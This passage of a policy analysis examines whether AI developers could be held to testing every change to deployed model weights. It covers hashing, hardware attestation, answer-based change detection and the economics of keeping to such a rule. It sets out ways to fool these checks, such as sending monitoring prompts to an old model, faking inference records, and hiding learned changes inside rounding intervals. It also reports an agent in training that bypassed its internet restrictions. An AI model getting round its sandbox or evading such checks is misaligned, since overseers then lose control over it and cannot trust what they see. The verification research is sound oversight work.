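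Changing a model's weights also complicates command responsibility. Under the directive, commanders have to use autonomous weapons in ways consistent with how the weapons were tested and approved, and operators have to be trained in what the weapons can and can't do. A crew that learned how one version behaves near hospitals may be wrong about how the next one behaves. If the weapon had changed itself during the mission, the commander would have to answer for behaviour that nobody had tested. This is a harder version of the problem Wilf-Townsend describes with the insurance agent.

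Fear of tampering has already led to a rule close to a freeze. The White House memorandum requires contracts or other means to ensure that no company or adversary can "materially modify" an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. On its face, that rules out a commercial model that the seller silently retrains every five hours. The memorandum is also meant to stop companies from being able to block the use of such a system, so a seller might have to keep an old version available after retiring it elsewhere. The purpose is to give the government control over changes, and it can approve them as often as it likes.

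### Why a state might refuse

An opinion piece from AFCEA, an American association for military communications specialists, says the department should drop the testing requirement altogether. It argues that testing after every software change cancels out the advantages of machine learning, that a split second can decide a battle, and that the rule puts the United States behind China, which it says is adopting the technology aggressively.

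A tested model can react as quickly as an untested one, so the point about split seconds is mistaken. Testing does leave the model without days or weeks of newer data, and the table suggests that this loss can be serious. The point about China would be stronger with evidence of what Chinese forces do, taken from a Chinese official or scholarly source. An American writer's claim that they are adopting machine learning doesn't establish whether they retest a weapon after retraining it. It therefore remains unclear whether China would accept a similar rule.

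Competition could also push armed forces to let machines make more decisions. The American targeting doctrine revised in April says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told reporters that a human is always involved in critical decisions now. If that changed, fixed and tested weights would matter more, because no operator could step in if a bad update led the system to choose the wrong target. However, the commanders most worried about speed might be unwilling to wait for the tests.

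The United States already accepts some loss of performance for the sake of testing, and it adopted that rule without waiting for its adversaries to do the same. In peacetime it could probably accept a norm requiring a few days or weeks of tests before each new version. A ban on learning aboard weapons would also change little for now, since its rules already make such learning hard to approve. A fixed interval of several months between versions would be much harder to keep in a war against an enemy who changes tactics every few weeks. Commanders would ask for an exemption, and the department seems to expect such requests, since its directive includes a waiver for urgent military need.

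## Verifying that deployed weights have not changed

An army or company that promised to test every new version of a model could still secretly load an untested one. An inspector could check for this using a fingerprint of the weights, a signed report from the hardware that runs them, or the model's answers, but the strongest evidence requires the owner's cooperation.

### What a hash proves

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, called a hash. A model with a trillion one-byte weights fills a one-terabyte file, which SHA-256, a standard hash function, reduces to 32 bytes. Changing a single weight from 117 to 118 changes about half of the hash's 256 bits. Two different files could share a hash, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair. A computer that hashes two gigabytes a second would take a little over eight minutes to process the file.

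A tester can record a 32-byte hash of the weights file on the day a model passes and compare it with the file's hash a year later. The developer can publish the hash without revealing the weights, because nobody can recover them from it.

A hash can't show how much has changed. Replacing the entire model gives a new hash, but so does saving the same weights in another format. The tester and the developer therefore have to agree on a format beforehand.

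The more serious gap is that a matching hash describes only the file the company showed the inspector. The company could be using a different file on other machines to serve its customers. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests saving hashed snapshots of the weights during training, along with a record of the training. An inspector could then use a neutral computing cluster to check that this training would have produced those weights. This helps establish where a file came from, but not whether the company is using it to serve customers.

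### Signed reports from the hardware

Attestation is meant to close this gap. It relies on what *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) calls a root of trust, such as a secret key in isolated memory, which signs a measurement of the system so that somebody elsewhere can rely on it. To check the weights on one server, it could work like this:

1. As the server starts, its processor hashes each program before running it and keeps the results where later programs can't alter them.
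2. One of those programs loads the weights, hashes them and adds the result to the list.
3. The inspector sends a random number. The processor puts it in a report with the hashes and signs the report with a key that the chip maker built in. The random number shows that the report is new.
4. The inspector checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hashes with the published values.
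5. Only if everything matches does the server receive the keys it needs to do its job.

The keys in the last step can decrypt the weights, which protects the developer from theft when the model runs on somebody else's machines. Keys that decrypt users' requests are more useful to an inspector, because a server with unapproved weights then can't read the requests. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone, works roughly this way. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running software listed in a public log can read it. Apple can still change the software, but outsiders can see that it has. The same design would expose a change of weights if the log covered the weight files too.

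The signed report describes the weights as they were when loaded. Software could change them afterwards, so the inspector also has to examine the measured programs for code that could train the weights or attach an adapter.

Parts of this already exist. *EnclaveX* (2026), a system for running AI on secure hardware, gives an inspector a report signed by an Intel or AMD processor and lets them confirm that the graphics chip is a genuine Nvidia Hopper in its confidential mode. Neither check identifies the weights by itself, so the second step is still necessary. *Ascend-CC* (2024), a design for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, checks the weights on the chip. The model's provider encrypts the weights and computes authentication codes from them, and the chip verifies these codes before running the model.

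Nvidia's confidential mode slows a Llama model with 8 billion weights by under 7% and one with 70 billion by close to zero, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that the extra encryption could still cause unacceptable delays in some uses.

Model size may be a bigger obstacle. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says Nvidia's confidential mode works only on single chips, though it relies on an older source and notes that Nvidia planned to support groups of chips. A terabyte of weights needs at least 13 Hopper chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If the limit still applies, an inspector could attest a small model but not the largest ones.

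### Watching the answers for changes

An outsider can look for changes without any help from the owner by asking the same questions repeatedly. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared two collections of answers, one from a reference model and one from the service under test. A simplified version of their measure counts k, the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. The distance between the collections is

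D = (average k within the first) + (average k within the second) − 2 × (average k between them)

If answers from the same collection agree at 20 of 50 positions on average, and answers from different collections agree at 18, then the distance D is 20 + 20 − (2 × 18) = 4. The tester then calculates how often chance alone would produce a distance that large.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test typically caught alterations such as coarser rounding of the weights 77.4% of the time, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It caught fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that didn't match those from Meta's published weights. A 5% false-alarm rate would account for only one or two of those mismatches.

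*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, and found that it distinguished one service's GPT-5 from OpenAI's. The paper cautions that passing doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts tried.

Later methods need far less text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), the tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token and records the log probabilities, which are the model's scores for the likeliest tokens. These wobble slightly even when nothing has changed, so the tester averages several samples and calculates

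S = average over tokens of |mean score before − mean score after|

This method detected a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. Adapter training was much harder to detect, because one step of it moved a small model's weights about 3,000 times less than one step of full fine-tuning.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none in 19 OpenAI services, which is weak evidence against the "stealth changes" the forum user alleged. But they set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, so they could have missed small changes.

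Only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes without them, using prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely. With sampling randomness set to its minimum, the model sometimes outputs one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change in the weights tends to break the tie, so the model then outputs only one of them.

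If the weights haven't changed and the two tokens are equally likely, three answers to one such prompt will all match a quarter of the time. They will match on all five of a tester's prompts only about once in a thousand tries. The method detected eight lasting changes in 23 days of monitoring 53 services. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion weights.

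These methods show that something changed, but not what, because new server software or a new standing instruction can look like new weights. When researchers asked four companies about suspected changes, two didn't answer and two said they couldn't share details. A frozen-weight norm also allows tested updates, so even if the weights had changed, the inspector would still need the test records to prove a violation.

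Gradual learning could also go undetected, because the log-probability study compared each day's scores with the previous day's rather than with those from release day. A dishonest company could avoid detection more simply by recognising the monitoring prompts and sending only those to the old model. Varied, ordinary-looking prompts would make that harder but would cost more.

### Rerunning a sample of answers

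An inspector with a copy of the approved weights can make a stronger check by running some of the company's answers through that copy. This is much faster than generating the answers, because the inspector already has the text and can process all of it at once.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the company saves a small record of the model's internal calculations as it writes. Every 32 tokens, the server takes the 128 largest values in the last layer and compresses them into 258 bytes. The inspector reruns the text and checks that the same values appear. The method made no errors in telling four models apart or in spotting altered instructions, but Ong and colleagues say slight fine-tuning would be much harder to detect.

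*INTELLECT-2* (2025) used TOPLOC to check work from untrusted computers. Checking took as little as a hundredth of the time needed to generate the answers, and could be limited to a random sample. An inspector who reruns a random 1% of answers has a 99% chance of including at least one of 500 bad ones.

TOPLOC has a loophole that matters for a frozen-weight norm. A company could generate its answers with an updated model, then run the approved model over the finished text to produce a record that passes the check. The record would show only that the approved model had processed the text, not that it had generated the answers.

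Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, close the loophole by fixing the random numbers that the model uses to choose each token. For every possible token i, the server calculates

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

and picks the token with the largest z. Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token, T controls how random the choice is, and gᵢ is a random number from a seed that the company shares with the inspector. The inspector repeats the calculation and measures how far the company's token falls short of the best one. With honest companies, more than 98% of tokens match exactly.

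The remaining mismatches come from numerical noise. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the chip and on how many other requests it is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model, run 1,000 times on the same prompt with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different outputs. An inspector has to tolerate this variation, which can hide a small enough change. When the researchers pooled results from different kinds of chip, they could no longer reliably detect the smallest faults in one of three models using their standard score.

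The table compares the methods. AUC here is the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one.

| Method | What the inspector needs | Smallest weight change caught | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Answers from both models | 42 steps of fine-tuning | Caught more than half the time |
| Log-probability tracking | The model's token scores | One step of fine-tuning | AUC 0.92 across all changes tested |
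| Tied prompts | Answers only | One step of fine-tuning | AUC 0.87 |
| TOPLOC | The weights and the company's records | Replacement by another model | No errors in its own tests |
| DiFR | The weights and the random seed | Rounding weights to 4 bits | AUC above 0.999 with 300 tokens |

Apart from the live monitoring, the results in the first three rows come from models with at most 9 billion weights. DiFR's main experiments covered rounding, wrong settings and software faults, but no fine-tunes, so it is uncertain how well DiFR would detect the changes from one night of learning.

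A mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer would remove the need to rerun the model. Ong and colleagues calculate that one such method would take about 23 days to generate the proof for a single 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-weight model.

### A model that learns while its file stays the same

Liu and colleagues' method, which trains changes small enough to vanish when rounded, shows how a file hash can mislead an inspector. Suppose that one of the sixteen values a stored weight can take is 0.50, and that everything between 0.45 and 0.55 rounds to it. Training can move the weight to 0.53, and the file will still store it as 0.50. The weights that produce the answers are

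W = Ŵ + M × tanh(sBA)

where Ŵ holds the released weights and M holds the distance from each one to the nearer edge of its interval. A and B are two thin matrices like those of an adapter, and s is a fixed number. The tanh function always gives a value between −1 and 1, and the computer multiplies it by M separately for each weight, so training can't push a weight out of its interval.

The released file therefore keeps its hash. For a model of 27 billion weights, that file is about 12.2 gigabytes. A second file of 0.1 to 0.4 gigabytes, which holds A and B, stores the learned changes. While the server uses the second file, the model's effective weights differ from the released ones. Deleting the second file restores the released model exactly.

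The updated models correctly answered 78% to 88% of the questions about obscure facts that the released models had got wrong. In one series of updates, the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell by 8.2 points after the first round of learning, before any change to the released file.

A rule based on the released file's hash would miss all of this, and so would an inspector who copied the weights from the server's memory and rounded them before hashing. Attestation would detect it if the report covered both every file that affects the weights and the program that combines them. Log-probability tracking can detect a single training step, so it would probably detect this too, although neither group tested the combination.

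Repeated updates can also use up the room inside the intervals. When Liu and colleagues built each update on the last, each round left 78% to 85% of the remaining room in their smaller model. Making more room requires rounding the weights again, which produces a new file with a new hash. A company could avoid running out of room by training a fresh second file from the released weights for each update.

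Liu and colleagues present the method as a way to make updates easier to audit, because the second file is separate and removable. If a company declared each second file and published its hash, an inspector could check that the deployed file matched the declared one. A rule that covered only the first file would miss updates made through the second.

### What even a good measurement leaves out

A server can pass a check of its base model while using an adapter or notes from earlier sessions to produce its answers. An inspector can measure adapters too, once a rule specifies which ones count. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a fine-tuning audit system that stores the base weights once and hashes only the small adapter matrices at each checkpoint, which takes less computation than hashing the full model. Notes change with every session, so an inspector can't check them against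 a fixed hash and could at most measure the program that reads them.

An inspector needs a copy of the weights to rerun answers, but most developers won't hand one over. That copy could instead run on secure hardware that reveals only the result. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* proposes this for safety tests, partly because it would also stop developers from tailoring their models to a test they had seen.

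Attestation also requires trusting the chip maker, since anyone who controlled its signing keys could sign a false report. A Chinese inspector would have to trust signatures from Nvidia, Intel or AMD, and an American one might have to trust Huawei's. The United States and China would probably both want a chip that neither could secretly control, or a separate measuring device that both had examined.

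Secure hardware is designed mainly to resist hostile software, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. It is usually meant to protect a customer's data from the company that runs the servers. But an inspector has to worry about an owner who has physical access to the chips, and researchers have broken secure hardware with physical attacks.

### What an inspector could confirm today

A cooperative company can already give an inspector good evidence that a model's weights have not changed, if the model fits on one chip. The inspector would record the hash of the tested weights, get a signed report from each server, and read the server software to make sure it can't train the weights or load undeclared files. Rerunning a random sample of real answers would help show that customers were using those servers and not others. For a model spread over many chips, the inspector might have to depend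 more on rerunning answers, which is less likely to detect small changes to the weights. Even an imperfect check could deter a company that has a lot to lose from being caught.

An unwilling state could refuse to provide the reports and keep its servers secret. If it offered a model to the public, outsiders could watch the answers for changes, but they couldn't tell whether an update had passed its tests. They couldn't query a model on a closed military network. An army that captured two enemy drones a month apart might extract their weights and find different hashes, which would prove that the enemy had updated its model but not that it had skipped the tests.

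## Whether a frozen-weight norm could survive competition

The chance of being caught deters a company only if the punishment would outweigh the gains from the forbidden updates. A simple game-theory model gives the size of punishment needed, and events in 2026 give some idea of how much delay AI companies will accept.

### Two companies and one rule

Suppose two companies sell similar models and have agreed to change deployed weights only in tested releases. If only one company updates its deployed model between releases, it gains g and its rival loses g, because customers leave the rival. If both do, neither gains on the other, and each bears a risk cost c from faults that reach customers before anyone has tested for them. The table uses g = 10 and c = 4, in arbitrary units of profit, and gives company A's result first.

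| | B freezes | B learns |
|---|---|---|
| A freezes | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| A learns | 10, −10 | −4, −4 |

If B freezes, A gains 10 by learning and 0 by freezing. If B learns, A loses 4 by learning and 10 by freezing. Learning is therefore A's better choice whatever B does, as long as c is less than g. The same is true for B, so both learn and each loses 4, although both would prefer a mutual freeze. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

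Many business customers want a model that stays the same, so let s be what a company earns from them by freezing. Let q be the chance that an inspector detects a violation and F the penalty for it. When the rival freezes, a company gets s from freezing and, on average, g − qF from learning. Freezing is then the best reply when

s + qF ≥ g

With g = 10, s = 3 and q = 0.5, the penalty has to reach 14.

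| Gain from learning (g) | Value of stability (s) | Chance of detection (q) | Smallest sufficient penalty (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.5 | 14 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.1 | 70 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | any | none |

Perfect detection only halves the penalty, while cutting the gain from 10 to 4 reduces the penalty to a seventh. A norm is therefore easier to sustain when companies lose little by following it than when they lose a lot but inspection is excellent.

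Companies might also keep to the rule with no regulator at all, if each expects the other to retaliate. Suppose they play a round with every release, and a company that catches its rival learning starts learning too, for good. Let δ be how much a company values next round's profit compared with this round's. Freezing is worthwhile if

δq(s + c) ≥ (1 − δ)(g − s)

With the same numbers and q = 0.5, δ must be at least two-thirds. Any ordinary business values profits two months away more highly than that. But a company that expects one more round to settle the race has a δ close to zero, so the threat of retaliation hardly deters it.

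The model treats the companies as equals, which the real ones aren't. If a challenger loses 3 under a mutual freeze because customers stay with the leader, the penalty would need to be 20 instead of 14. A release rule would hurt a challenger less than a freeze would if the challenger could still overtake the leader with its next tested version.

### A performance loss measured in months

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score has been rising by about 15 points a year since April 2024. If keeping weights fixed between releases cost a model 2 points, the loss would equal

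(2 / 15) × 12 = 1.6 months of progress.

The 2 points are hypothetical, since nobody has measured the loss on this index.

AI companies have accepted delays of about this length. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks last August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic has postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*.

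| Delay | Length | Index points at 15 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first Claude model | about 6 months | 7.5 |
| OpenAI's training pause, August 2026 | 2 weeks | 0.6 |
| From the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 2 to 7 weeks | 0.7 to 1.9 |
| Anthropic's next pre-training run | at least 6 weeks | 1.7 |

The first figure is too high, because the index was rising more slowly when Anthropic held Claude back. The others are close to or below the hypothetical loss from a freeze. A company that loses six weeks once and never catches up is as badly off as one whose model is always six weeks behind. The comparison doesn't hold if a freeze slows progress. If it cut the yearly gain from 15 points to 13, the gap would be 2 points after one year and 10 after five.

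How much a 1.6-month loss matters depends on how close the competitors are. Amodei says that only a few months often separate the leading American companies, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. The loss could change which American company leads, but it wouldn't put a Chinese one ahead. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei suggested that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that on safety. The same share of today's lead over China, a quarter, would be 1.5 to 3 months, about enough to cover the loss from the freeze in this example.

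### What companies did in 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. By June it was calling for a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs" in several countries stopped under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). The game predicts this retreat, since a company that freezes regardless of what its rival does can end up with the worst result in the table.

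Anthropic acted alone anyway. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with nearly the same access as employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", which Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes as short of a full endorsement.

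The training delay followed on 30 November, with Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He promised to extend the delay if safety and security weren't good enough by January, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Anthropic also put off the general release of some advanced models, though it had launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier.

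Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the six-week delay, according to Reuters figures cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). The company had only just floated and its share price was volatile, so one morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does count against the idea that announcing such a delay is commercially disastrous.

OpenAI's restraint was brief too. In late September, after an agent in training bypassed its internet restrictions, the company said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models, the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The next day it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which according to Mowshowitz cost a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra and scored one point lower on a widely used index, so customers lost little. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the September pause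 had either ended by then or left most of the work on that model unaffected. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development, and that the company expanded its monitoring in response.

On 29 September, six technology companies signed a White House accord that calls for outside checks on their AI work. President Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let some evaluators in. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says these evaluators aren't getting the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. This access matters a great deal for a frozen-weight norm, because an evaluator who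 had it could compare the weights in service with the test records, which would raise q.

These events are fairly good evidence that leading companies will accept a delay of several weeks after a frightening incident. They are weaker evidence for a lasting norm, because each company chose its own delay and could end it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company asking everyone to slow down is the one currently winning. None of the companies promised to keep deployed weights fixed, though one of Anthropic's measures comes close. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to help build more powerful ones. A model that changed every five hours could never complete the wait, so the rule works only for fixed versions.

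### Models that anyone can retrain

A norm for developers doesn't bind people who download an open-weight model. They can retrain it every night on their own machines, and no outsider will know. Safeguards may not stop them from misusing it either. In a test Mowshowitz describes, the Chinese open model GLM-5.3 broke into a Firefox browser that lacked the latest fixes, for about $1,000 and without refusing.

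That is a serious gap in safety, but it needn't make the norm commercially unsustainable. Suppose the best open model is six months behind the best closed one, or 7.5 points on Epoch's index. If nightly learning added 2 points to the open model's score, it would still be 5.5 points behind its frozen competitor, and most customers would have no reason to switch.

Specialised work is different, because training on one company's records can improve a model's performance on a narrow task far more than its score on a general index. An insurer might prefer a retrained open model to a frozen closed one. Closed-model companies could keep much of this business if the norm allowed customer adapters after a short test. The norm could also bind whoever runs a model for the public, which would cover hosting companies but not private use.

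### Agreements between rivals

Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking the law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat such a deal as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, which the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, can forbid. Existing exemptions protect companies only in part. A lawsuit filed on 18 September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow development, according to *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an article credited to ChatGPT. The article presents proof of harm to consumers as the weakest part of the case.

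In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The carmakers had agreed not to compete on a technical improvement, rather than to fix prices, and a critic could describe a joint agreement to freeze model weights the same way.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both an exemption and new regulation, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the companies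 didn't need a waiver to talk about safety.

AI companies can probably share safety information without breaking antitrust law. In 2014 the American antitrust agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The legal treatment of a frozen-weight norm could therefore depend on its terms. An agreement to run the same safety tests before each release would look like an ordinary technical standard, while an agreement to release no more than once every two months would look like a limit on output. A required test that took two months would have much the same effect as that limit, so the companies would need a safety reason for its length.

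The White House accord encouraged the companies to meet and agree on safety standards, but a voluntary accord doesn't change the Sherman Act or stop private lawsuits. A statute would solve most of the antitrust problem, because companies can obey the same law without making an agreement with each other, as medical device makers do when they follow the FDA's rules on updates.

### Liability, insurance and procurement

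Lawsuits can reduce the gain from cheating even if no inspector notices it. Suppose an untested update has a 2% chance of causing harm for which the company must pay 100. The expected cost is 2, which lowers g from 10 to 8 and the necessary penalty from 14 to 10.

Amodei wants new AI laws to leave this pressure in place. He would hold companies responsible when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the legislation. A company that skipped a test all its competitors ran would have trouble showing reasonable care, so the courts would partly enforce a widely followed norm. Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that liability isn't enough on its own. Some harms would cost more than any company could pay, and others, such as the discrimination in Wilf-Townsend's insurance example, are hard to trace to one developer or one update.

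Insurers could apply the pressure earlier. They can build up a claims history for a fixed version but have much less data on a model that changes nightly, so they might charge more to cover such a model or exclude untested updates. This is a guess based on how insurance generally works, and it depends on insurers finding out when a model has changed.

Large buyers can enforce a freeze without a court by withholding contracts. The White House memorandum on national security already calls for terms that stop suppliers from materially changing a model without the government's approval. Losing those contracts could make F large. But a company could satisfy such a clause by keeping one frozen version for the government and updating another for everyone else. To support a general norm, the clause would have to cover every model the supplier deploys, and companies with few government customers would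 probably object.

### Agreements between states

When Anthropic raised the idea of a global pause in June, it pointed to treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The main treaty, between the United States and the Soviet Union, lasted from 1988 until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it. Inspectors could count launchers and watch factories, but model weights are much easier to hide. The Council on Foreign Relations describes Anthropic's proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control.

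A frozen-weight treaty would require less of each state than a pause, but it would be harder to verify. Inspectors might notice if a pause left large computing centres idle or doing other work. A nightly weight update would fall far below the computing limits in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

Neither government has shown much interest in slowing down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's first proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The two countries agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help each side learn of a dangerous update after the fact but doesn't limit either side's updates. Any wider agreement would probably have to leave out military models, because commanders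 would want to retrain them quickly in a war.

### Why the norm might collapse

The strongest argument that the norm would collapse is that continual learning might become much more valuable. If a model could learn a whole job the way Patel's video editor does, customers would pay far more for it than for a frozen one. Then g would be many times larger than the value of slightly fresher data, and too large for any plausible fine to offset. Even customers who now insist on stability might change their minds.

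The gain could also compound. Anthropic warned investors in November that it might "imminently" reach the point at which, as its own policy defines it, AI dramatically accelerates progress. A company that thinks a few weeks' lead will let it build the next model much sooner has little reason to fear later retaliation. It may also suspect that its rivals think the same way, and start continual learning first for that reason alone.

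The norm becomes harder to maintain as more companies take part. If six companies each have an independent 90% chance of keeping to the rule, the chance that all six do is only 53%, and one defector is enough to give the others an excuse to break it. Anthropic's change of policy in February suggests that even a company founded on safety concerns won't keep an unconditional promise while competitors advance.

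### Why it might hold

The best argument that the norm could survive is that it would restrict developers much less than a pause would. The largest developers already release fixed versions, and the economic studies suggest that they would lose little by learning from customers a few months late. On this view, g is small, perhaps smaller than s for many business products.

Companies built on fast updates, such as Cursor and the advertising platforms, would have the most to lose and might need exemptions. The rest would mostly be promising not to start something they don't do yet, which is easier than giving up a profitable practice. This suggests a norm would be easiest to adopt before anyone has a successful product that learns continuously.

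Amodei's proposed legislation would help a frozen-weight norm survive, since it requires outside testing and lets regulators block a release. It would amount to a strict release rule if each change to deployed weights counted as a new model, but if only major new models counted, a company could keep updating its deployed weights between them.

The two cases differ most over the size of g. If continual learning is worth a month or two of ordinary progress, a law with moderate penalties could probably hold American companies to tested releases. If it lets a model do whole jobs that a frozen one can't, the norm would fail soon after someone demonstrated this, unless governments enforced the norm much more strictly than anything they signed in 2026. The cases also make different assumptions about the future of the race. Retaliation works among companies that expect to compete for years, but fails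 once one of them thinks it can win outright. Domestic enforcement can't control what happens abroad, but with a lead of six to 12 months, the United States could accept a small loss without China's agreement. It would have much less room to do so if that lead shrank to a few weeks.
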